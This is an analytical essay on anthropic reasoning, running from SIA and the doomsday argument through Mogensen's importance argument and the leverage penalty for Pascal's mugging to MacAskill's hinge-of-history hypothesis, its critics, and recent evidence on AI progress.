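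*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* contends that anyone who rejects SIA must accept the doomsday argument and even odder conclusions. *Against Self-Location* (2024) argues that reason doesn't require either rule's answer. No physical process randomly assigned you one of all the human lives there will ever be, so you may assign whatever probabilities you like to your position, and no one has to accept the doomsday argument. This view avoids the bad results but offers no guidance on which probabilities to assign.

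### Being important instead of early

In *Doomsday rings twice*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2019) bases a similar argument on our being among the most important people who will ever live. Humanity has recently become able to destroy itself, and may soon be able to secure its future by spreading to other planets. If so, people alive now can affect whether an enormous future happens. Earlier generations couldn't foresee which of their actions would matter to it, and later ones will have far less at stake.

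Mogensen measures a person's importance by the largest expected difference that any action open to them could make to the total value of history. This measure doesn't depend on success, so somebody who could have reduced the risk of extinction but didn't try is still important.

Suppose there will be 100 billion people if humanity dies out during this dangerous period and 100 trillion if it survives. In both cases, the 10 billion people who live during the period are the most important. Under SSA, the chance of being one of them is 10% if humanity dies out and 0.01% if it survives. The first chance is 1,000 times the second, so a person who initially gives early extinction a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19, should raise those odds to 1,000 to 19, or about 98%. Harris points out in *Summary*, a short guide to the paper, that the precise figures matter little. With 200 billion people in the case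 of early extinction, the result is still about 96%.

Mogensen rejects the older argument from birth rank but thinks his own avoids its flaw. He starts with the presumptuous philosopher. She doesn't know her birth rank among all the observers in the universe, so it can't offset the extra weight SIA gives the larger theory. But she knows that she is here now, at a place and time that only she occupies on either theory. Under SSA, a random observer is a trillion times less likely to be there if there are a trillion times as many observers, so the trivial fact that she is here now cancels the extra weight.

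The same goes for us, but this seems to let the doomsday argument back in. If being here now has already cancelled SIA's preference for a long future, nothing seems left to cancel the evidence of our birth rank. Mogensen replies that nothing needs to, because our birth rank tells us nothing further. If somebody occupies your place and time even when humanity dies out early, being here now already implies that you were born before everyone who exists only if humanity survives. That accounts for the whole factor of 1,000, and your exact rank adds nothing to it. But being here now doesn't imply that you are important, so Mogensen treats your importance as new evidence with its own factor of 1,000, and says that using SIA against it as well would be double counting.

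This last step fails on his own figures. Whether or not humanity survives, 10 billion of the first 100 billion people are important. Once you know that you are among the first 100 billion, the chance that you are important is 10% in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Learning that you are important therefore gives you no further evidence about whether humanity survives, even though being here now doesn't entail that you are important.

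| Evidence added at each step | Odds of early extinction, according to Mogensen | Odds on his population figures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 19 | 1 to 19 |
| SIA's preference for more people | 1 to 19,000 | 1 to 19,000 |
| You are here now | 1 to 19 | 1 to 19 |
| You are among the most important 10 billion | 1,000 to 19 | 1 to 19 |

Tomasik notes that some people understand SIA as favouring worlds with more copies of you specifically. Both of Mogensen's hypotheses contain 10 billion people as important as we are, so SIA in this sense doesn't change the odds between them. Mogensen's argument works under SSA alone, but so does the older one, and together they still shift the odds by only one factor of 1,000.

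Mogensen considers avoiding the conclusion by supposing that the danger never passes, so that most people who ever live face a similar risk. But with a 15% risk of extinction every century, humanity would have less than an even chance of lasting 450 years. He prefers to avoid the conclusion by supposing that we can do almost nothing about the long-run future. The workings of vast institutions may prevent anything we try from having an effect, leaving us as helpless as the triceratops were against the asteroid. We could then live in an unusually important period without being unusually important ourselves.

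This isn't enough for somebody who relies on SSA alone. We would still be among the first 0.1% of humans if humanity survives, and our birth rank would still favour early extinction by 1,000 to 1. Powerlessness helps only those who have already rejected the older argument, as Mogensen tentatively does. In *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, Mogensen (2023) later criticised MacAskill's reasons for doubting that our era is especially influential.

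### The leverage penalty

Yudkowsky came to the subject from a problem he named Pascal's mugging in 2007. A stranger tells you that he runs this world as a simulation and will save a googolplex of lives (10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰) if you give him five dollars. On one common approach, the prior probability of a hypothesis halves with every extra bit needed to describe it. But a googolplex takes few bits to describe, so the promised benefit can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. If you decide by multiplying the two, you should pay him. Worse, the expected value of everything you do will depend on ever less likely stories about ever larger numbers, and the sum doesn't converge.

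The economist Robin Hanson proposed a leverage penalty, which lowers a hypothesis's prior probability in proportion to the number of people it says one can affect. The penalty reflects the fact that very few people can have that much influence over others. If ten people control the fate of N others, a person drawn at random from all of them has about a 10/N chance of being one of the ten. This reasoning is much like SSA, applied to influence instead of birth rank.

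The penalty can be measured in bits of evidence, each of which doubles the odds. Since 10⁵⁰ is about 2¹⁶⁶, a claim to affect 10⁵⁰ lives needs about 166 bits to reach even odds. A claim to have won a lottery with a one in 10⁸ chance needs about 27. Yudkowsky thought 166 bits was attainable, but a reader replied that it would be hard for a novel argument to provide so many independent bits.

In 2013 Yudkowsky imagined a character called Pascal's Muggle, who applies the penalty so strictly that no evidence can change his mind. The stranger opens a gap in the sky, and people in the next street scream. The Muggle still won't pay, because no evidence a human brain could take in would overcome a prior of one in a googolplex. A few days later a colleague shows him simple equations that account exactly for dark energy. He rejects them because they would allow humanity to have a googolplex of descendants,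 which would give people alive today too much influence.

The Muggle could do better by calculating the expected number of lives saved. Suppose the gap in the sky is a billion times more probable if the stranger is honest than if he is lying. The probability that he can save N lives then rises from 1/N to a billion divided by N, so paying him saves a billion lives on average, whatever N is. The Muggle should therefore pay the five dollars, even while practically certain that the stranger is lying.

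Yudkowsky finds this an odd state of mind. If the sky opened, he would conclude that his prior had been wrong and listen carefully to whatever the stranger said next. He admits this isn't proper Bayesian updating, but he thinks it is excusable in a mind that can't work out all the implications of its beliefs in advance. He still sees no better prior, because without some such penalty the expected values don't add up to a finite total. He would combine this penalty with the one for complexity, because otherwise a promise to save N lives has an expected value of one life for every N, and the total over all values of N is infinite.

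One reader asked about a stranger who offers one person a moment of unimaginably intense pleasure. The offer affects nobody else, so a penalty based on the number of people affected doesn't apply. Yudkowsky suggested counting the elements of the causal network instead. That might cover some of these cases, but it isn't clear that intense pleasure needs more elements.

### Whether early humans should expect great influence

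Yudkowsky doesn't think the penalty should make people doubt that they can affect the future of the galaxy. He supposes that the part of the universe we can reach might support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that its fate depends on the 10¹¹ or so people who live before an intelligence explosion, when machines rapidly improve themselves. He puts the prior probability of being in such a position at about 10⁻⁶⁸, which takes 226 bits of evidence to overcome. But if only people on early Earth have experiences like ours, looking around the room provides that much evidence. People born at such a time should expect plenty of reasonably likely opportunities to affect enormous numbers of others, so they needn't rely on tiny probabilities.

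Looking around the room shows that we are not among the later inhabitants of a vast future, but it doesn't show that there will be any, because we would see the same room if humanity were about to die out. Under SSA, a life on early Earth is about 10⁶⁹ times more probable if no vast future follows, so the doomsday argument returns in a much stronger form. To keep his optimism, Yudkowsky needs SIA or some other way to block that argument. In a comment elsewhere, he acknowledged that the penalty may lead people to conclude that they are probably in a simulation, where they would have much less influence.

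He also argues that people who work on reducing the risk of extinction needn't be much more modest than everyone else. If 10,000 people make a major contribution to a project that saves the future, being one of them is only 10⁷ times rarer than being an early human. That adds about 23 bits, far fewer than 226, but these bits are harder to get because so many people wrongly believe they are important. If one person in 1,000 does, the belief provides about 10 of the 23 bits, and the rest must come from evidence that the project works. Yudkowsky rightly objects to dismissing all such evidence as further delusion, since nobody who did that could find out that they mattered.

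### Changing the decision instead of the probability

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz regards the leverage penalty as a crude fix. In his view, people took their values as given and didn't want to pay muggers, so they changed the probabilities, whereas he would change how we decide. Muggers carry guns rather than bananas because people don't hand over money to somebody with a banana. Similarly, paying whoever names the largest number attracts liars. Mowshowitz would therefore refuse the stranger at first but pay once the sky opened, since somebody who can do that doesn't need to lie for five dollars.

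This is sensible advice about strangers, but it doesn't remove the need for a penalty. Suppose that a policy of paying would lead to a million deaths through wasted money, and that one such stranger in 10²⁰ can really save 10¹⁰⁰ lives. Paying still saves 10⁸⁰ lives on average. When a reader raised essentially this objection, Mowshowitz replied that before he meets the stranger he must treat the chance of a genuine offer as negligible. In saying so, he conceded much of what the penalty was for. He also argued that people in other worlds face the same choice and reason as he does, so refusing could have equally vast benefits. That might be true, but he gave no reason to expect those benefits to be larger than those of paying.

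Mowshowitz also says that calculating a bigger impact should make you more excited about an opportunity. The penalty does prevent this when the only evidence is someone's claim, but it makes little difference when we can check the figures. Even if the prior for saving 20,000 birds is ten times lower than the prior for saving 2,000, the difference hardly matters after a careful count.

Several readers preferred to limit how much any outcome can be worth. If nothing can be worth more than 10²⁰ lives, a one in 10³⁰ chance of saving a googolplex lives is worth less than a billionth of a life, so you can refuse to hand over your five dollars without needing a leverage penalty. But under that limit, a future with 10⁸⁰ lives would be worth no more than one with 10²⁰. Mowshowitz doesn't think our values should have such a tight limit.

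## The present century as the most influential in history

The hinge of history hypothesis is that people alive now are among the most influential who will ever live. This is a stronger claim than that they are early humans, which is true of everyone who lives before humanity settles the galaxy, if it ever does. The name comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who wrote in 2011 that "We live during the hinge of history." Parfit thought that humanity would soon be able to transform its surroundings and itself, and that if it acted wisely for a few centuries, it would survive its most dangerous period and could spread through the galaxy. He had written in 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history, but he never argued for the claim at length.

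William MacAskill examined the hypothesis in a 2019 forum post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, and in a revised version, *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (2020, updated 2022). He describes two views that would support Parfit. On one, we can now destroy ourselves but will soon become wise enough, or spread out enough, to be safe. On the other, somebody will soon build a technology, most likely superhuman AI, that lets whoever controls it lock in their values for the rest of time. MacAskill concludes that the hypothesis is probably false.

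### Influence as good done per unit of resources

MacAskill asked whether people who care about the far future should spend their money now or invest it for their successors. At a real return of 5% a year, a fund grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so spending now is better only if today's opportunities are exceptional.

He accordingly defines the influence of a time as the expected good that one can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time rather than investing it, which includes recruiting more altruists. Like Mogensen's measure of importance, his doesn't depend on whether people use their opportunities, but it does depend on what they know. A hunter-gatherer whose choices happened to settle the whole human future, but who had no way of knowing this, doesn't count as influential.

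The revised paper compares the influence of people instead of centuries, which were the subject of the 2019 post. MacAskill points out that a farmer in the Central African Republic may have no access to the opportunities that make a century influential. The paper's hypothesis also includes a vast future, so for it to be true, we must be among the most influential of an astronomical number of people. If 100 trillion people are still to come, the prior probability of being among the million most influential is one in 100 million, the same as the chance of winning the lottery in Yudkowsky's example.

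### How much depends on the prior

MacAskill reached his prior differently in the 2019 post. He gave civilisation a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years, which implies an expected lifetime of at least a million centuries. If each century is equally likely to be the most influential, this one has a 1 in a million chance. He raised this to 1 in 100,000 by counting only the first tenth of the centuries, since later ones have less of the future left to affect.

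He then asked how often people would have had seemingly good evidence that they lived at the hinge of history when they didn't. He guessed at least one century in every hundred, given the founding of the great religions, the Reformation and the world wars. The revised paper adds the Chinese minister Li Si, who urged his king to conquer the rival states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". If such evidence is certain to appear at the real hinge and appears in 1% of other centuries, the likelihood ratio is 100, which raises a prior of 1 in 100,000 to only about 1 in 1,000. After allowing for some general ways in which our time is unusual, MacAskill settled on a probability between 0.1% and 1%, and called the figures very unstable.

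A low prior isn't always an obstacle to belief, since any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is extremely improbable. But MacAskill compares the hinge hypothesis to finding the pack in perfect order. As with the triple lottery win, there is an obvious alternative explanation, in this case that we are reasoning badly. We notice the events of our own time more than those of other times, and people who want more done about extinction have a motive to think it likely.

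The philosopher Toby Ord agreed in the comments that the evidence couldn't overcome such a prior, but rejected the prior. Extinction, or a permanent lock-in of values, can happen only once, so an early occurrence rules out a later one. Earlier centuries should therefore get more of the probability. Ord used Laplace's rule of succession, which says that if something has not happened in n periods, and we know nothing about its rate, the chance that it happens in the next is 1/(n + 2). Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, which gives 1 in 2,002. Ord preferred to count lives. By his figure about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so the coming century is equivalent to about a twentieth of history so far, and the chance is about 5%. (A variant of the rule that he liked better halves both results.)

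The table compares these priors with a simple alternative in which each century has a 1% chance of containing the decisive event if it hasn't already happened. The last column uses MacAskill's likelihood ratio of 100.

| Assumption | Prior for this century | Evidence needed for even odds | Probability after evidence of 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chance for each of 100,000 centuries | 1 in 100,000 | about 100,000 to 1 | 0.1% |
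| Laplace's rule, counting centuries | 1 in 2,002 | about 2,000 to 1 | 5% |
| 1% chance each century, none so far | 1% | 99 to 1 | 50% |
| Laplace's rule, counting lives | about 5% | about 19 to 1 | 84% |

Depending on the prior, the same evidence can leave the hypothesis very improbable or make it very likely. The higher priors also rest on assumptions. A 1% chance per century can't have applied throughout our species' history, because the probability of getting through 2,000 such centuries is about two in a billion. The risk must have begun recently, for example with nuclear weapons, but that claim already uses evidence about the present. Ord conceded a similar problem with Laplace's rule, which makes it very surprising that the event hasn't happened yet.

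MacAskill also objected that the rule gives absurd answers to similar questions. The first person would have to be 50% confident of being the strongest person ever, even if she knew that billions would follow. And if there were only three people, their chances of being the most influential would add up to three quarters, although one of them must be the most influential. Ord replied that he wouldn't use the rule for strength, only for events that pre-empt later ones. This seems right for extinction and lock-in, but as MacAskill pointed out, the century when such an event happens needn't be the one when people can do the most about it.

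### Extinction and the size of the future

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argued that the 2019 prior implied far too little danger. If humanity has a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years, and every century is equally risky, the risk of extinction per century is only about one in a billion. Shlegeris would instead start from present dangers and estimate how long humanity will last, because we know more about the dangers. If nuclear weapons alone pose a 0.1% risk of extinction each century, and this never changes, humanity should expect to last about a thousand centuries.

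William Kiely, another reader, found the mistake in the calculation. MacAskill had divided one by the average number of centuries to come, when he should have averaged the chance that this century is the most influential across each possible number. If the world ends this century, this is the most influential century left, and if it ends in the next, this is one of two candidates. With a 1% risk of extinction each century, the average future is 100 centuries long, so MacAskill's method gives 1%. The correct average is about 4.7%, because the high chances in short futures raise it.

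MacAskill agreed that he had got this wrong, and in March 2020 he amended the post to make the prior of one divided by the number of centuries conditional on civilisation lasting that long. He argued that we can set short futures aside, because being the most influential person in a small history matters much less than being the most influential in a vast one. The revised paper therefore makes the vast future part of the hypothesis. Shlegeris accepted that the change answered his objection about extinction.

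Kiely objected that a future may be short only because people who had the power to make it long failed to prevent a disaster. Mogensen developed this objection in his reply to MacAskill in the journal *Analysis*. For Parfit, the hinge of history is a time when our survival is in doubt. On MacAskill's definition, if we knew that we lived at the hinge, we would know that humanity was going to survive, so preventing extinction would not be urgent. The low prior therefore applies to a stronger claim than the one people like Parfit usually make.

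Mogensen suggests requiring only that the expected future population be astronomical, which is compatible with a high risk of extinction. But then the argument from a low prior fails. If there is a 10% chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last, the prior probability of being among the million most influential people from now on is at least 1 in 77,000. This is far higher than MacAskill's figure of one in a million trillion, which is for a future of a trillion trillion people.

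But nearly all of that higher probability comes from futures in which humanity dies out and we are influential partly because nobody comes after us. A commenter had made this point to Ord in 2019, adding that the probability of great influence over a *long* future was still tiny. Ord replied that on his prior a future ten times as large is about a tenth as likely, so futures of every size contribute equally to the expected population, much as the leverage penalty cancels the size of a mugger's promise. He admitted that this did not quite answer the point about influence. Mogensen's correction shows that the prior doesn't rule out Parfit's claim, but only evidence about particular dangers can show whether we can do anything about them.

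### Early, or influential as well

Shlegeris's other objection still applies after the revision. He thinks our position is strange mostly because we are early, and that early people could quite plausibly be influential. A small population on one planet can die out more easily than one spread across many stars. If about a tenth of the first 100 billion people are alive today, living in the most influential century is only ten times as surprising as being among those 100 billion. He concludes that the argument should make us doubt that we are early humans, rather than doubt that early humans have much influence. We would not be early if the future is short or if we are in a simulation.

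MacAskill accepts that being early matters. He adds that present economic growth can't last, since even 2% a year for 10,000 years would bring output to 10¹⁹ times today's world economy for every atom in the galaxy. Someone who thinks there is just a 10% chance that the most influential time is one of unusually fast growth should give at least a 10% chance to its falling within the present 10,000-year period. Spread evenly over those 100 centuries, that gives our century a 1 in 1,000 chance, already a hundred times the 2019 prior.

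He replies that this doesn't distinguish our century from the next few, which is what a donor needs to know. But a donor doesn't need to compare this century with one a million years away, because no fund is likely to last that long. If money can be saved for only the next 1,000 years, and each of those ten centuries is equally likely to be the most influential, the prior for this one is 10%. MacAskill concedes that the restricted claim is much more plausible, though he still thinks it unlikely. The case for saving then depends much less on the prior and much more on his second argument.

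### Whether later people will know more

That argument is inductive. An educated European in 1600 thought that witches could summon storms and that mice arose from piles of straw. He did not know how long humanity might last, could have done nothing about an asteroid, and probably approved of torturing heretics. We would rather he had left his money to us than spent it himself. People have become more influential over time as their knowledge and moral understanding have improved. Both should keep improving, so we should expect our successors to be more influential than we are.

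The comparison is less convincing for recent times. The 2019 post says that even in 1990 people were still unaware of the risks from AI. Carl Shulman, a researcher who had influenced MacAskill's thinking, replied that Alan Turing and other founders of the field had discussed them, and that people had feared engineered plagues since the early twentieth century. An altruist in 1960 could have worked on either risk with very little competition, and may have been better placed than one today. MacAskill admitted that his claim had been too strong and was probably wrong. The revised paper says that such risks were "knowable" by then and that the argument is "not quite as clear-cut" for 1920 or 1970, but that we are still better placed.

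Mogensen finds the conclusion odd because causes run forwards in time, so people in 1600 affected everything that came after them, including us. MacAskill can call them less influential only because he treats what they could achieve through later people as investment, and Mogensen can't find a clear rule for what counts as investment. Spending time to create more altruists is investment, but changing a society's values through its religious institutions seems to be direct spending. The natural rule would be that investment means giving something up now for a benefit in the distant future. But then all work for the sake of the far future would be investment, and the definition alone would settle MacAskill's question.

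What has to increase is also ambiguous. Suppose that a unit of resources did one unit of good in 1600, whether spent or invested, and does 100 units today either way. Direct spending has become a hundred times as effective, but saving has never been better than spending, so the trend is no reason to save now. MacAskill would have to show that spending has been falling behind investment, or soon will be. He compares only what direct spending could achieve at different dates, so Mogensen's objection seems decisive against the argument as it stands, though not against the common-sense point that waiting lets us learn.

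### A special time by the calendar

In 2024, a cruder version of the argument from a low prior reached a wider audience through the essayist Freddie deBoer's *The Temporal Copernican Principle*. He argued that we should assume we don't live at a particularly important time, just as astronomers assume that the Earth has no special place in the universe. If our species lasts 300,000 years, a life of 100 years covers about 0.03% of that time (he wrote .33%). He added that growth had slowed since about 1970, and that smartphones matter much less than sanitation or electricity.

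Scott Alexander (2024), in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, replied that the chance of an event falling in a given lifetime depends on the type of event. Asteroid strikes are spread evenly over time, so 0.03% is the right chance for the largest in human history. Great playwrights are spread evenly over all the people who have ever lived, about 7% of whom are alive now. Inventions follow technological and economic progress. Alexander estimates that about 20% of that progress has happened in deBoer's lifetime when measured by proportional growth in world output, and 15% when measured by productivity, which allows for the slowdown.

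Alexander takes 15% as the chance that the greatest advance so far falls within such a lifetime. He doubles this because there have been two economic changes on the scale of the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which gives a prior of about 30% for another in our lifetime. For an apocalypse he tentatively suggests 7%, but admits that he doesn't know how to turn the share of people now alive into a probability. One way is to use Richard Gott's version of the doomsday argument, which Ord mentions in his comments. If we are equally likely to be at any point in the sequence of all humans, the chance that it ends before the number born so far grows by 7% is 0.07 ÷ 1.07, or about 6.5%.

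These figures are rough, but they show that deBoer was wrong to treat all years alike. They don't show that this is the most influential century, since a fourth economic revolution could follow a third. Alexander also notes that clear evidence can easily outweigh a low prior. Few babies are born in Los Angeles, but one who could see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should conclude that it was born there.

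### The evidence since 2025

MacAskill has since moved towards the view he once doubted. In a 2025 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he compared two ways of making predictions: assuming that the present is typical, and working out in detail what is driving events. From an informal comparison, he thought the detailed approach had made better predictions about the coronavirus, solar power and AI. He also argued that investment in AI is rising from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once, so the next five or ten years "really are a special time". He gave no new probability to replace his earlier 0.1% to 1%.

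Those successful forecasts would not be enough on his original figures. To get from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, he would need a kind of evidence that misleads people in fewer than about one century in 10,000, and a few good predictions about other subjects can't establish that his evidence is that reliable. The forecasts should count for much more with somebody who starts at 1% or 10%.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse see "a serious chance" of AI far smarter than humans within a decade. Once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers, they expect something like a century of technological progress in ten years, even if computing power stops growing and AI doesn't speed up its own development. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from Forethought, where MacAskill works, calls it "reasonably likely" that some values or institutions will become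 permanent this century, and rates this as at least as likely as extinction. An AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because it can copy itself and check the copies against the original.

Measured AI progress has also accelerated. In November 2026 the independent evaluator METR, which Anthropic had given access to internal data, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

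This is good evidence that the period is eventful. It is weaker evidence that a given person can do much about the outcome, which is what counts on MacAskill's definition. Shulman pointed out that the first people to work on a neglected problem usually achieve far more than those who join later. Suppose doubling the number of people working on AI safety always does the same amount of good, so that the value of one extra person is inversely proportional to the number already there. If the coming decade matters 100 times as much as the 1960s did, but 1,000 times as many people are trying to shape it, an extra person now has a tenth of the influence one had then. Even within the same decade, someone who decides what an AI is trained to value may have enormous influence while most people have almost none.
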